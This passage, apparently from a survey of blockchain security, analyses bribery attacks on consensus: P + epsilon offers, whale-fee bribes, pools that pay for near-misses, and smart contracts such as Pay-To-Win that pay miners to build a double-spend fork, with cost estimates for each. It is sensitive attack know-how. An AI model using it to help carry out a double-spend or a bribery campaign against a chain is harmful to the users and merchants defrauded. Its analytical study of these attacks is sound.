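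A small cost of joining is enough to keep miners honest if they expect no others to join. The deposit in the example is larger than what a miner earns in the whole period, and locking it up in an unfamiliar contract probably costs something. If joining costs 0.1 coins, such a miner earns 9.9 by joining and 10 by staying out, so honesty is a strict equilibrium again. Karakostas and colleagues find much the same for effective bribes, which are paid only if the attack succeeds. Everyone being honest is a Nash equilibrium as long as no participant can carry out the attack alone.

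An attacker can fix this cheaply, though, by paying each miner who joins a sign-up fee of 0.2 coins whatever happens. Joining is then strictly better in every row. If the attack never starts, at most two miners have joined, so the attacker loses at most 0.4 coins. Leshno and colleagues analyse a contract that goes further and pays for each block on the attacker's branch, whether or not that branch wins. If every miner is too small to affect the outcome, a payment slightly above the normal block reward makes attacking strictly better for each of them. The surviving honest equilibrium is therefore a gap in the theorem, but it offers little protection against an attacker willing to pay something up front.

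The other assumptions matter more. The contract relies on a perfect oracle, a mechanism that reports events on the target chain to the second chain in real time and that nobody can manipulate. Miners who doubt the oracle have to worry about losing their deposits even if they follow the instructions. The model also assumes that the attack raises miners' total income. A fall in the coin's price could cancel out that gain, which Zhang and colleagues give as one possible reason why they knew of no such attack on a major cryptocurrency. They also suggest that miners may not hear of the offer, or may refuse it out of altruism.

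The second chain must also be secure, and its security can't depend only on its validators being rational, because someone could then bribe them too. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume a chain that is safe because most of its participants are honest. But if one chain can have such participants, the target chain might as well. This is compatible with their advice that designers should rely on honest participants or the police instead of rationality, though it means the attack works only where miners with more than *t* of the power would accept bribes.

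### How much money, and would miners take it?

Because *L* is finite, no reward scheme can outbid every possible budget. The same is true of a bank, whose employees could also be bribed with enough money. Whether a realistic budget is enough depends on the chain.

Bitcoin's fixed reward is 3.125 bitcoins per block. Suppose an attacker wants to replace six blocks and pays miners slightly more than the reward for each block on the new branch. If every miner switches at once, as in the model of Leshno and colleagues, the attacker needs seven blocks and pays about 22 bitcoins, plus enough to match the fees. If 30% of the hash power refuses, the honest branch keeps growing. The new branch then gains on it by an average of 0.4 blocks for every block found on either branch, so the attacker needs about 12 blocks to get ahead, at a cost of 38 bitcoins. If 45% refuses, the attacker needs about 39 blocks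 and 120 bitcoins. These are gross amounts, and an attacker who wins can recover much of the money. If half or more refuses, the attacker can no longer count on winning, however much it pays per block. The share of miners who would accept a bribe therefore matters more than the size of the reward.

Rational miners may refuse to attack even if the briber has a large enough budget, because they also consider losses that come from outside the reward scheme. They have to believe that the payment will arrive and, if it depends on the attack succeeding, that enough other miners will join.

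### Does it matter that anyone can join?

The inequality *B* > *L* applies whether or not a chain is permissionless, but openness affects the size of *L*. Ford and Böhme exempt systems whose members are known to each other and bound by contracts, because the threat of lawsuits can deter misconduct. They make a similar exception for a national cryptocurrency that only identified citizens can use, since the police could find and arrest an attacker. These penalties, like the bribes, come from outside the protocol. An anonymous miner in an unknown country faces none of them, so *L* shrinks to what the protocol can withhold or confiscate and what the miner's own property might lose in value.

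Free entry also makes it harder to assume that only a limited share of participants will misbehave. A company that runs a database on its own servers can estimate how many will break down. Leshno and colleagues argue that in an open system, the number of dishonest participants depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

Whether a system can punish the right people also depends on how open it is. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) considers a chain that keeps running even when honest participants go offline. Two groups with equal resources each build a branch without hearing from the other. One group is honest, and the other only pretends that the network has cut it off. When both branches become public, a newcomer cannot tell which group was lying, so any rule that punished the liars would punish the honest group if the roles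 were reversed. The paper proves that no protocol of this kind can make attacks by half or more of the resources expensive without also harming honest participants. If honest stakeholders always stay online and messages arrive within a known time, a protocol can use deposits to punish only the attackers, as long as they hold less than two thirds of the stake.

A protocol can limit what bribed miners can do, so Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's verdict on permissionless blockchains is too broad in one respect. Leshno and colleagues construct a variant of Bitcoin, called Stubborn Nakamoto, that anyone can join. A node waits until a block is deep enough in the longest chain, then waits a little longer to find out whether any other node could have accepted a conflicting block. If so, it halts. Otherwise it accepts the block and never reverses it. As long as messages between honest nodes arrive within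 a known time, two honest nodes that are online never accept conflicting payments, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This guarantee doesn't depend on rewards, so offering miners more than the protocol pays them cannot break it.

The drawback is that a bribed majority can halt the system, and users then have to agree on a new starting block by some other means. Some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, since earlier impossibility results show that no protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress when most of the power is dishonest.

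## How can a bribe succeed when the attacker ends up paying nothing?

Buying seven Bitcoin blocks outright costs an attacker about 22 bitcoins, even if some of the money comes back later. But an attacker can also get every miner to do what the attacker wants without owing any of them money, by promising to pay only in a situation that the promise itself prevents.

### Changing a game with promises alone

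*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any move or fine anyone. The outsider can only promise the players extra money for certain outcomes, and the players believe the promises. The *k* in the title is the amount the outsider ends up paying.

In their example, two players each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. A player alone on a machine gets 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. Sharing a machine halves the payoff, to 3 each on the fast one and 2 each on the slow one. The outsider wants them to use different machines, and promises player 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine and player 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

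| | Player 2 picks fast | Player 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Player 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Whatever the other player does, player 1 now does better on the fast machine (13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2), and player 2 does better on the slow machine (4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6). So they pick different machines, and the outsider owes nothing.

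Theorem 1 gives the price of bringing about any chosen outcome *z* in a finite game:

price of *z* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> [*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, the others play *z*) − *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*, the others play *z*)]

Here *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is player *i*'s payoff without any promises, and *x* runs over all of that player's moves. For each player, the outsider works out the most that the player could gain by abandoning *z* alone, and adds up these amounts. The proof is short:

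1. The outsider wants *z* to be a dominant strategy for every player. Promising money for any other move would only make this harder, so all the promises are for playing *z*.
2. For every combination of moves by the others, the promise to a player must at least match what that player could gain by doing something else.
3. When the others play *z*, this is the gain from abandoning *z* alone. Everyone does end up playing *z*, so the outsider has to pay this amount.
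4. The other combinations never happen, so the outsider can promise as much as necessary for them at no cost. Promising slightly more than necessary in one of them makes *z* strictly better there, which dominance requires.

Suppose the outsider wanted both people on the fast machine. Each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one (4 instead of 3), so this outcome would cost the outsider 2. Getting them to use different machines costs nothing, because neither person gains by moving. In general, an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium (Corollary 1). Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, report errors in the older paper's results about steering players towards a whole set of acceptable outcomes, but they extend the zero-price result.

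### The attacker's fork is already an equilibrium

In the fork-choice game, "everyone mines on the attacker's fork B" is a Nash equilibrium, since a miner who returns to A alone gets 0 instead of 25. The price of this outcome is therefore zero. Everyone mining on A is also an equilibrium, but that doesn't raise the price, which depends only on the outcome the attacker wants.

Better reward schemes can have the same weakness. Under Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's scheme, the only miner still following the rules earns nothing if everyone else ignores blocks that build on the old branch. To make the attack cost the attacker money, a scheme would have to pay that miner more than it pays miners on the winning branch. That is hard under proof of work, where the winning branch is by definition the true ledger.

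### The P + epsilon attack

Andrew Miller devised the attack against SchellingCoin, a scheme in which people vote on a fact and everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward P. Under a P + epsilon offer, someone who votes for the false answer gets P if that answer wins and slightly more than P if it loses.

Buterin applied the idea to mining. The attacker starts fork B, which contains a double-spend, and promises 25.01 bitcoins for each block on B if B loses.

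| | You mine on A | You mine on B, no offer | You mine on B, with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others mine on A | 25 | 0 | 25.01 |
| Others mine on B | 0 | 25 | 25 |

With the offer, mining on B earns a miner more in both rows. Everyone therefore mines on B, B wins, and the attacker keeps the money. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the same method, in which the attacker promises to pay a miner only for making the wanted move when the others do something else.

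Even a miner who is certain that B will lose earns more by mining on it, because the attacker has taken on the risk of failure. Buterin suggests that the attacker double-spend against many victims at once, so that no single victim has much reason to fight back. The attacker could also bet on a fall in the coin's price.

### Money held ready and money paid

Suppose an attacker wants to replace six blocks at today's reward of 3.125 bitcoins, and promises miners 3.135 bitcoins for each block they mine on B if B loses. A real offer would also have to match the transaction fees on A. The attacker needs enough money in escrow, set aside where miners can count on it, to cover every block that B might need.

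On average, that comes to about 22 bitcoins if every miner switches, 38 if 30% of the hash power refuses and 121 if 45% refuses. Buying the blocks outright would cost almost the same, but here the attacker pays nothing if B wins. A careful attacker would set aside more in case of bad luck.

The attacker pays nothing only if the attack works. If miners with 60% of the hash power refuse the bribe, B has about a 6% chance of ever overtaking A. An attacker who gives up after the two forks have grown by 100 blocks in total, which takes about 17 hours, owes roughly 125 bitcoins for the 40 or so blocks mined on B.

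Buterin points out that the size of the promised bribe depends on the block reward and the length of the fork, but not on the cost of half the world's mining machines. He concludes from this that proof of work has "virtually no cryptoeconomic security margin at all".

### Guided, effective and P + epsilon offers

The three kinds of offer look similar to a miner but cost the attacker very different amounts. The table uses the same six-block fork and assumes that every miner switches if the attack works.

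| Offer for each block on B | Is everyone mining on A still an equilibrium? | Paid if B wins | Paid if B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided: 3.135 whatever happens | No | 21.9 | 3.135 per block |
| Effective: 0.01 if B wins | Yes | 0.07 | 0 |
| P + epsilon: 3.135 if B loses | No | 0 | 3.135 per block |

An effective bribe is cheap, but it gives a miner who expects the others to stay on A no reason to move. A guided bribe does give that miner one, but the attacker has to pay every time. Like a guided bribe, a P + epsilon offer breaks the honest equilibrium, but it costs the attacker nothing if it works.

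The guided bribe has to be larger than the block reward because a miner on a losing fork forfeits the reward. Karakostas and colleagues study proof of stake, where a validator can sign two conflicting blocks and still collect the normal reward if the attack fails. In their model without penalties, even a tiny guided bribe stops honesty from being an equilibrium.

### When one player decides the outcome

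*The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a 2015 post by DanielVarga on the LessWrong forum, restates the attack as a game with 99 players. Players who side with the majority get 10 points. If the attack succeeds, everyone loses 1 point, and if it fails, the attacker pays 11 points to each player who joined it.

| | You stay honest | You join the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 10 | 11 |
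| Attack succeeds | −1 | 9 |

Joining isn't a dominant strategy, because the table leaves out a case that a commenter called Woett found. If the other 98 players split 49 to 49, the last player decides the result, and gets 10 by staying honest but only 9 by joining. There is also an equilibrium in which 50 players are honest and 49 join. An honest player who switched would drop from 10 to 9, and a joiner who switched would drop from 11 to 10. DanielVarga accepted the point.

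Woett's objection assumes that everyone loses if the attack succeeds. In Buterin's mining table, a miner loses nothing when B wins, so a miner whose choice decides the result gets 25 either way, and mining on B is still dominant. The objection matters for miners whom the attack would hurt, such as those who own a lot of the coin.

Karakostas and colleagues prove that similar split equilibria exist for guided bribes. Some participants take the bribe, but together they hold slightly too little power for the attack to succeed. Everyone else refuses, because one more taker would make the attack succeed, and that taker's bribe would not make up for the fall in the coin's price.

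Buterin replied to Woett that such a finely balanced split could not last among large numbers of players who make mistakes and act at different times. Since nobody can prove that a player's chance of deciding the result is above any particular level, he prefers to assume it is zero. The 99-player game supports his view, because the other 98 players would split evenly only about 8% of the time even if they all tossed fair coins. By joining, the last player would lose one point in those cases and gain one or ten points in the rest, for an average gain of about five points. Woett's case matters more in mining if a few pools hold most of the hash power, because a pool with a fifth of it decides the outcome far more often than one player among 99.

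An attacker can also promise to compensate any voter whose vote is decisive. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space for a very low price. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and each would lose θ if the sale went through. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus θ if that vote is decisive. Voting yes is now better in every case, so all three do. Since the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes.

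In the 99-player game, the attacker could promise an extra 2 points to everyone who joins if exactly 50 players join. The deciding player then gets 11 instead of 9 for joining, which makes joining dominant. If all 99 join, the attacker still owes nothing. This would be harder to arrange in mining, where nobody counts votes and the attacker would have to estimate how close the race was from how quickly each fork grew.

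Dal Bó finds several cases where the developer has to pay. If she can reward neighbours only for how they vote, or only for the result, she has to spend about 2θ to be sure of winning. She also has to pay if the neighbours dislike the act of voting yes, perhaps because it troubles their conscience or because others can see how they voted.

In mining, however, the protocol's own reward can outweigh that kind of reluctance. Suppose a miner feels 5 bitcoins' worth of shame about mining on B. If everyone else is on B, the miner still prefers 25 bitcoins and the shame to earning nothing on A. Everyone mining on B therefore remains an equilibrium in which the attacker pays nothing, as long as the shame is worth less than the block reward. The attacker only has to raise the promised bribe from 25.01 bitcoins to slightly more than 30.

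### Would miners believe the promise?

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the players are sure they will be paid. This is a strong assumption here, because the attacker has to pay after losing. Suppose a miner is certain that A will win and must choose between 25 bitcoins on A and a promised 25.01 on B. The miner will stay on A if the risk that the attacker won't pay is more than about 1 in 2,500. The attacker can offset this risk by promising more. A promise of 50 bitcoins would still attract a miner who thought there was almost a 50% chance of getting nothing. The larger promise costs the attacker no more if the attack works, but it doubles the escrow.

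Buterin lists three ways to make the promise credible: a smart contract, the attacker's reputation, or an escrow agent the miners trust. The 2024 survey *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* still calls the P + epsilon attack theoretical, although it mentions a demonstration contract on Ethereum.

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* describes a related attack that uses a threat instead of a promise. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, a leader proposes a block and a committee of validators votes for the newest block. One part of a voter's reward, *r*, depends on the next leader including the vote in the next block. Suppose the next leader announces in advance that they will include only votes for an older block, so that they can push the newest one off the chain and take over its valuable transactions. If enough voters obey,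 the attack succeeds and those who obeyed earn *r*. Voters who disobey don't earn *r*, whether or not the attack succeeds.

If the attack fails, though, the obedient voters don't earn *r* either, because they voted for the wrong block. A voter who expects failure is therefore indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so the attack fails in some equilibria. An attacker who will also lead a later slot can remove these equilibria by threatening to leave out the later votes of anyone who disobeys. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of voting in that later slot, so obeying is worth at least *r*/32 more than disobeying, even if the attack fails.

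The threat has the same credibility problem as the promise. A leader earns money for each vote they include, so carrying out the threat would cost them money. The proposed solution is for the leader to put collateral in a contract that destroys it if they don't follow through. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* objects that voters still have to trust the attacker.

### Can the attacker see what miners do, and can miners wait?

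The outsider in *K-Implementation* can see which move each player made. Proof of work makes this fairly easy, since a block on B is evidence that its finder was working on B. The attacker and the miners also need to agree on when B has lost, which requires a deadline and a reliable way to check which fork is longer.

Miners' private information need not stop a briber, because the briber wants every miner to do the same thing and can promise an amount that would satisfy the most reluctant miner needed. Monderer and Tennenholtz construct a game in which no amount of money brings about the desired outcome, but in that game the outsider wants players to do different things depending on facts that only they know.

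The tables also assume that all miners choose once, at the same time. Real miners can watch the forks grow and switch after any block. Waiting doesn't help a miner acting alone as long as the offer lasts until the race is over, because a block on B pays at least the normal reward whichever fork wins, while a block on A is worthless if B wins. But watching the race could help a group of miners collect the bribe while keeping B from winning.

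The offer also has to cover the whole race. Suppose the escrow contains 22 bitcoins, enough for seven blocks, but 30% of the hash power refuses the bribe and B needs twelve blocks to win. Miners have good reason to mine the first seven blocks on B. Whoever finds the eighth gets nothing from the attacker if B loses, so anyone who expects B to lose goes back to A. The attacker then owes all 22 bitcoins even though the double-spend failed. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention this kind of risk as an open problem, since the outsider may have to pay offers it never meant to pay if something goes wrong in the system. They also list rival outsiders with different goals and collusion among the players as open problems.

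### Buterin's remedies

One remedy is for miners to collude against the attacker. Suppose they find 100 blocks, 51 on A and 49 on B. A wins, and the attacker owes about 1,225 bitcoins for the blocks on B. The miners together earn 2,500.49 bitcoins, compared with 2,500 if they all stayed on A. Buterin notes that the gain is larger under schemes that share a fixed total among the winning side, because the miners then collect the full 2,500 plus the 1,225.

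Miners could try this without a central organiser by each choosing B at random with a probability below one half, such as the 40% in Buterin's example. With 99 equal miners, B would then win by accident about 2% of the time. At 49%, miners would earn more in bribes, but B would win about 42% of the time.

But each miner can do better by breaking the agreement. If B pays an individual more than A, choosing B with 51% probability is better than 49%, and always choosing B is better still. If everyone reasons this way, everyone chooses B. In the LessWrong discussion, Buterin agreed that "superrational" players would choose B slightly less than half the time. Such players assume that others who reason the same way will make the same choice, so they don't expect to defect alone. DanielVarga thought this made the attack easy to see through, but admitted that the assumption works best for exact copies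 of one player, and that real people have to guess how others think.

Enforceable agreements would solve this. Dal Bó shows that voters can make a bribe as expensive as they like by signing contracts with one another, for example one that requires anyone who votes yes to pay those who vote no. They need enough money and a way to enforce the contract. Anonymous miners can't go to court, but they could deposit their own funds in the same kind of smart contract the attacker uses. They would have to set it up before any attack, without knowing whether one will come.

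Buterin's other remedies raise the amount that the attacker has to promise. In a voting scheme, the voters in each round could decide who deserved a reward in the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every future round too, which in theory requires an unlimited escrow. But the attacker can instead pay everyone in one distant round. Voters in the round before it then expect the corruption to succeed and have a reason to go along with it, and so on back to the present. The escrow is also limited because future rewards are worth less than present ones. If a voter earns 25 coins a year and the interest rate is 5%, all of that voter's future rewards are worth about 500 coins today.

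A simpler way to get the same result, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down large deposits and to put more of the deposits at risk the closer the vote is. In a nearly even split, the losing side loses its entire deposits. The P + epsilon attack still works, but the attacker has to promise more than the deposits instead of slightly more than one round's reward. Buterin thinks it may be reasonable to assume that nobody has that much money. Bitcoin miners put down no deposits, so he suggests adding them to mining, along with penalties for supporting two forks at once.

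Buterin also concedes that proof of work has survived despite this flaw, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of winning. The escrow figures fit this explanation, because once half of the hash power refuses the bribe on principle, the attacker must expect to pay for every block on B. But Buterin adds that anyone who relies on altruism to protect proof of work must also accept that it protects the simplest kinds of proof of stake.

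## How can an attacker pay miners who do not trust them?

The P + epsilon attack works only if miners believe the attacker's promise, and they have little reason to. The attacker and the miners may not know each other's names, and neither side can go to court. If the attacker pays first, a miner can keep the money and continue mining honestly, while if the miner works first, the attacker can take the blocks without paying. Even if both keep their word, the attacker's fork may still lose the race, and one of them must bear the loss.

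### Renting hash power

Bonneau considered three ways to pay miners. The simplest is to pay the owners of mining machines directly, in any currency, to work on blocks the attacker chooses. Online exchanges for mining power were already renting out machines, typically for up to 3% more than the machines would have earned by mining. But a miner who has taken the money can still mine for their own benefit. The two sides therefore have to trust each other or the exchange, and this need for trust also makes it hard for the attacker to stay anonymous.

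The attacker could instead open a mining pool that pays its members more than it earns. Pools measure each member's work by counting near-misses, which are hashes that miss the threshold for a block but meet an easier one. If near-misses are 1,000 times as common as blocks and a block earns 3.125 bitcoins, a pool that charges no fee pays 0.003125 bitcoins for each near-miss. The attacker might pay 0.0032 bitcoins, which no honest pool could match without losing money.

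A pool that pays for near-misses removes most of the need for trust. A near-miss shows which block the miner was working on, so the attacker pays only for work on the chosen fork. Miners can leave as soon as a payment fails to arrive, so they risk only their most recent earnings. The pool pays them even if the chosen fork loses, so the attacker bears the risk of failure. Bonneau left open how quickly miners would move to a pool that paid better.

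A pool operator can still end up paying members for useless work if they hand in their near-misses but hold back the rare hash that would complete a block. Velner, Teutsch and Luu (2017) used this to design an attack on ordinary pools in which a smart contract pays members to withhold solutions from the operator. The contract enforces the payments, so members don't have to trust the attacker. If members are rational, an attacker with a single mining machine could in theory destroy every large pool without losing money.

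Bonneau's third option is to put the bribe into the fork itself. On the main chain, the attacker moves some coins between their own addresses. On the fork, a conflicting transaction sends the same coins to a series of addresses that anyone can spend from, one for each new block. Whoever finds the next block on the fork can take the next payment. Miners can see the payments, but these exist only on the fork. If the fork loses, the miners get nothing and the attacker keeps the coins, so the miners bear all the risk. Bonneau added that most miners ran standard software, which would ignore a shorter fork however much money it contained.

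In Bonneau's simplest model, the attacker pays only a small premium, because the miners also collect the ordinary rewards on the winning fork. At today's reward, a 3% premium on six blocks is about 0.6 bitcoins. But the miners who found the six original blocks would lose 18.75 bitcoins if the attack worked, so they could spend up to that much on bribes to keep others on the main chain. The attacker would then have to pay at least as much.

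### Whale transactions

Liao and Katz's *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin* describes a "whale attack", in which the attacker pays miners through transaction fees. The idea came from a real Bitcoin transaction, possibly a mistake, whose sender had attached a fee of 291 bitcoins. The attacker secretly mines a fork while the seller waits for six blocks. Once the goods arrive, the attacker publishes the fork and adds a transaction with a huge fee for each new block until the fork is ahead. Nobody needs to verify anything beyond what Bitcoin's rules already check, and the attacker pays nothing if the fork loses. Liao and Katz calculated how much a miner would want for taking that risk.

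Suppose the attacker has 20% of the hash power and a miner has 10%. The fork is six blocks behind, and the miner assumes that nobody else will join.

- If the miner joins, the fork has 30% of the hash power against 70%. It has to gain seven blocks, and the chance of this is (3/7)^7, or about 0.27%. If it wins, the miner can expect a third of the new blocks on it.
- If the miner stays, the main chain is almost certain to win, and the miner can expect one in eight of its new blocks.

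The miner therefore joins only if a block on the fork pays at least (1/8) ÷ (0.0027 × 1/3), or about 141 times the ordinary reward.

Liao and Katz then simulated the attack using the Bitcoin pools' shares of mining power in the summer of 2016, with the largest pool, at 18.8%, as the attacker. With a six-block gap, the cheapest plan was to bribe the next four largest pools, which brought the total to 76.4%. This cost about 768 block rewards on average, or 9,600 bitcoins at the time. Smaller miners want larger bribes because their own move does less to help the fork, so bribing nearly all miners cost about 2,600 block rewards.

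Winning over only the next two pools was far more expensive. With 53.2% of the hash power, the fork can fall far behind before it wins, and the bribe miners want grows enormously with the gap. The simulated bribe averaged about 3 × 10^23 block rewards, many times more bitcoins than will ever exist.

The size of the gap matters just as much when most miners join. For the 76.4% plan, a gap of three blocks cost about 40 block rewards and a gap of one cost 2.5. An attacker willing to wait for a lucky run can shrink the gap by mining several blocks in secret before paying the seller.

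Liao and Katz describe their figures as upper bounds, mainly because a miner who expects others to join would accept a much smaller bribe. They also point out that the attack would be extremely expensive if every pool had less than 1% of the hash power. Concentrated mining makes bribery cheaper in their model, because a large miner who joins makes the fork more likely to succeed.

### Promising the later bribes in advance

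In the whale attack, the attacker makes one offer at a time, and miners have to guess whether more will follow. In *Analysis of Bitcoin Vulnerability to Bribery Attacks Launched Through Large Transactions*, Ebrahimpour and Sayad Haghighi (2021) reduced the cost by removing this doubt. In their version, the attacker's first secret block moves the bribe money to a set of new addresses. The attacker then publishes the private keys, the secret numbers needed to spend the coins, one after another as the fork grows. The attacker needs about a seventh of the hash power, enough to find one block on average while everyone else finds six.

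The attacker announces the whole schedule of bribes at the start and commits to it, for example through a smart contract. Ebrahimpour and Sayad Haghighi calculated the best schedule for an attacker with 21% of the hash power and a fork six blocks behind, using the pool shares of July 2019 and a block reward of 6.25 bitcoins.

| Blocks behind | Promised bribe (bitcoins) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 25.51 |
| 5 | 6.43 |
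| 4 | almost nothing |
| 3 | 72.25 |
| 2 | 37.02 |
| 1 | 8.60 |
| 0 | almost nothing |

The largest payments come in the middle. Because of them, the second-largest pool, which has 13% of the hash power, can count on other miners joining once the fork is three blocks behind, so it is willing to start for 25.51 bitcoins. Liao and Katz's formula, which leaves out the other miners, puts the required payment at about 268 bitcoins.

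This schedule costs 105 bitcoins on average, but the attack succeeds only 43% of the time. A failed attack costs the attacker little, because the bribes disappear with the fork and the miners who joined get nothing. With commitment, miners therefore know that the attacker will keep making the promised payments, but they still don't know whether the fork will win. These results come from a mathematical model, and Ebrahimpour and Sayad Haghighi did not build the attack.

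One proposed defense is to limit how many bitcoins a single block can move, relative to the block reward. A limit on each transaction would not be enough, since an attacker can split a large payment among many addresses.

### Paying miners to work on something else

*When cryptocurrencies mine their own business*, by Teutsch, Jain and Saxena, describes an attack that does not require other miners to join the fork. The attacker mines a secret fork alone. Each time the public chain gains a block, the attacker offers a prize for solving a separate hash puzzle that is as hard as finding a block. Rational miners divide their machines between the puzzle and ordinary mining until both pay equally well. This leaves less hash power on the public chain, so the attacker can overtake it with a minority of the total.

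Suppose the attacker has 40% of the hash power and offers a prize equal to the block reward. The other miners split their 60% evenly, so the public chain has 30% and grows more slowly than the attacker's fork. To get one block ahead, the attacker expects to pay three prizes, or about 9.4 bitcoins at today's reward. In general, an attacker with a share *p* who wants to keep the public chain's share at *p* − *ε* has to offer a prize of more than

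(1 − 2*p* + *ε*) / (*p* − *ε*)

block rewards. Small attackers pay much more. With 10% of the hash power, holding the public chain at 5% takes a prize of 17 block rewards for each puzzle.

A contract can easily check the work by confirming that a hash is low enough. Miners don't have to care whether the attack succeeds, but they do have to care where the prizes are paid. If the attacker pays on the public chain, the fork can replace the blocks that contain those payments, and the attacker gets the prizes back along with the double-spent coins. Teutsch and colleagues suspect that this would work only once, because cheated miners would be wary of another offer. The attacker can instead offer the prizes outside the attacked chain, but miners then need some other reason to believe they will be paid.

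An attacker with more than about 38.2% of the hash power can profit without double-spending. When the secret fork takes over, the attacker collects the reward for every block on it, which can be worth more than the prizes. With 40%, the attacker expects to break even after spending six block rewards on prizes, or about $36,000 at the September 2015 price. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets the prize money back.

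This analysis was theoretical. It used expected values and assumed that every other miner divides their machines as the equilibrium predicts. The attack would be easy to notice. In the example with a 40% attacker, new public blocks would arrive about every 33 minutes instead of every ten. A seller who saw this could wait before sending the goods, but couldn't tell from the slowdown who was behind it.

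### Contracts that check the miner's work

*Smart contracts for bribing miners* (McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn, 2018) presents three contracts for Ethereum, which still used mining at the time. The attacker and the miners can read such a contract before they commit to it, and neither side has to rely on the other's honesty.

**Rewriting history.** The attacker places a contract with a deposit in the first block of the fork. The contract checks that it is at the right position in the chain and that the fork's other records are as the attacker wants, for example that a certain payment no longer exists. It then pays the miner of each new block. Since the contract is part of the fork, it needs no information from another chain. But it disappears if the fork loses, so miners still risk going unpaid, as they do with whale transactions. McCorry and colleagues mention a use that many miners might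 consider legitimate. A software bug had locked 519,000 ether in a set of digital wallets, and the owners could have offered miners a fifth of it to mine a fork that unlocked the rest.

When two Ethereum miners found a block at about the same time, the losing block, called an uncle, could still earn up to 2.625 ether, compared with 3 for a block on the main chain. An attacker could pay the other miners to produce only uncles and produce all the main blocks alone. The attacker could then censor transactions by choosing which ones entered the ledger. For each uncle, the attacker only had to pay the missing 0.375 ether plus a small bonus, because the protocol paid the rest.

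Each main block could include two uncles, so an attacker with a third of the hash power could hire everyone else. An attacker with just over a quarter could hire about half of the network and have more hash power than the remaining miners. Ethereum's later move to proof of stake ended uncle rewards and therefore this subsidy.

**Harming another currency.** The third contract pays ether to miners who damage Bitcoin by producing empty blocks, which confirm no user payments. Kroll, Davey and Felten had named this kind of attack after Goldfinger, the James Bond villain. The attacker wants the coin to lose value, perhaps because they own a competing one, and does not need to double-spend.

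A contract can check that a Bitcoin block is empty with little computation. The header, a short summary at the start of each block, includes a single hash that represents all the transactions in it. In an empty block, the only transaction is the one that pays the miner, so the hash in the header is the hash of that transaction. The contract can compare the two without reading anything else.

McCorry and colleagues tested a prototype in October 2017. Their blog post *Smart Contracts and Bribes*, on Bentham's Gaze, reports that a check cost about $0.50 per block.

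The miner bears very little risk. Bitcoin accepts empty blocks, so the miner still gets the fixed reward and gives up only the fees, and the contract pays for the empty block itself. The attacker, however, may get little for the money. If miners with 60% of the hash power take the offer and the rest refuse, Bitcoin still has 40% of its usual capacity, unless the bribed miners also reject everyone else's blocks. In their talk on the contracts, McCorry and colleagues say they assumed the attacker could bribe enough miners, and they leave open how an attacker would reach that point.

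The contract must be able to verify the behaviour the attacker is paying for. McCorry and colleagues criticise an earlier design that pays miners for proving they found a block that the target chain then abandoned. That contract can't check whether the abandoned block was valid, so the attacker might pay for a useless one.

*Cross Chain Bribery Contracts* (Tran, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a contract on one chain that rewards miners who extend a fork on another, and also rewards computers that accept the fork's blocks. The design exists only as an outline in pseudocode. It is hard to see how the contract could tell whether a computer had switched to the fork, since anyone can copy the fork's blocks and submit them.

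### Paying miners even when the attack fails

Judmayer and colleagues combined the advantages of these designs in their Pay-To-Win attack, in which the attacker needs no hash power. A contract on Ethereum holds the money, so the money survives whatever happens on Bitcoin.

1. The attacker pays a seller in bitcoins, waits for six blocks and receives the goods.
2. The attacker funds the contract and gives it templates for seven replacement blocks. Each template fixes the block's transactions, and one of them includes a payment that sends the same coins back to the attacker.
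3. Miners work on the templates. They may change only the nonce, the link to the previous block and a field where they enter an Ethereum address for their payment.
4. A miner who finds a low enough hash submits it to the contract, which checks the hash and confirms that the rest of the template is unchanged. The attacker uses the solution to complete the block and publishes it on Bitcoin. The bitcoin reward for the block goes to the attacker.
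5. When one fork has won and several more blocks have confirmed the result, the contract pays the miners.

The contract pays miners the full Bitcoin reward, in ether, for their blocks on the attacker's fork, whichever fork wins. If the attacker's fork wins, the contract also pays them the bonus and compensates the miners of the six blocks that the fork replaced. Without this compensation, those miners would have a reason to oppose the attack, as Bonneau's counter-bribing miners do.

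Ethereum can easily check a block's hash but not every rule of Bitcoin. With the templates it doesn't have to check every rule, because the attacker wrote the transactions and is the only one who loses if they are invalid. The payment address is inside the block, and changing it would change the hash, so nobody can steal a solution by copying it.

Zhang and colleagues' contract needs a perfect oracle to report events on the target chain. In Pay-To-Win, however, the attacker has a reason to report that the fork lost, to avoid paying the bonuses, and the miners have a reason to report that it won, to collect them.

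#### What it costs

Judmayer and colleagues assume that a Bitcoin block earns 8.25 bitcoins, made up of the fixed reward of 6.25 at that time and 2 in fees. The bonus is 1 bitcoin per block and running the contract costs 0.5. If every miner is rational, the fork needs seven blocks, and the attacker has to lock up enough to cover every possible payment:

(6 × 8.25) + (7 × 9.25) + 0.5 = 114.75 bitcoins.

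But the attacker also collects the bitcoin rewards for the seven new blocks, which cancel out most of what the contract pays for them. A successful attack therefore costs

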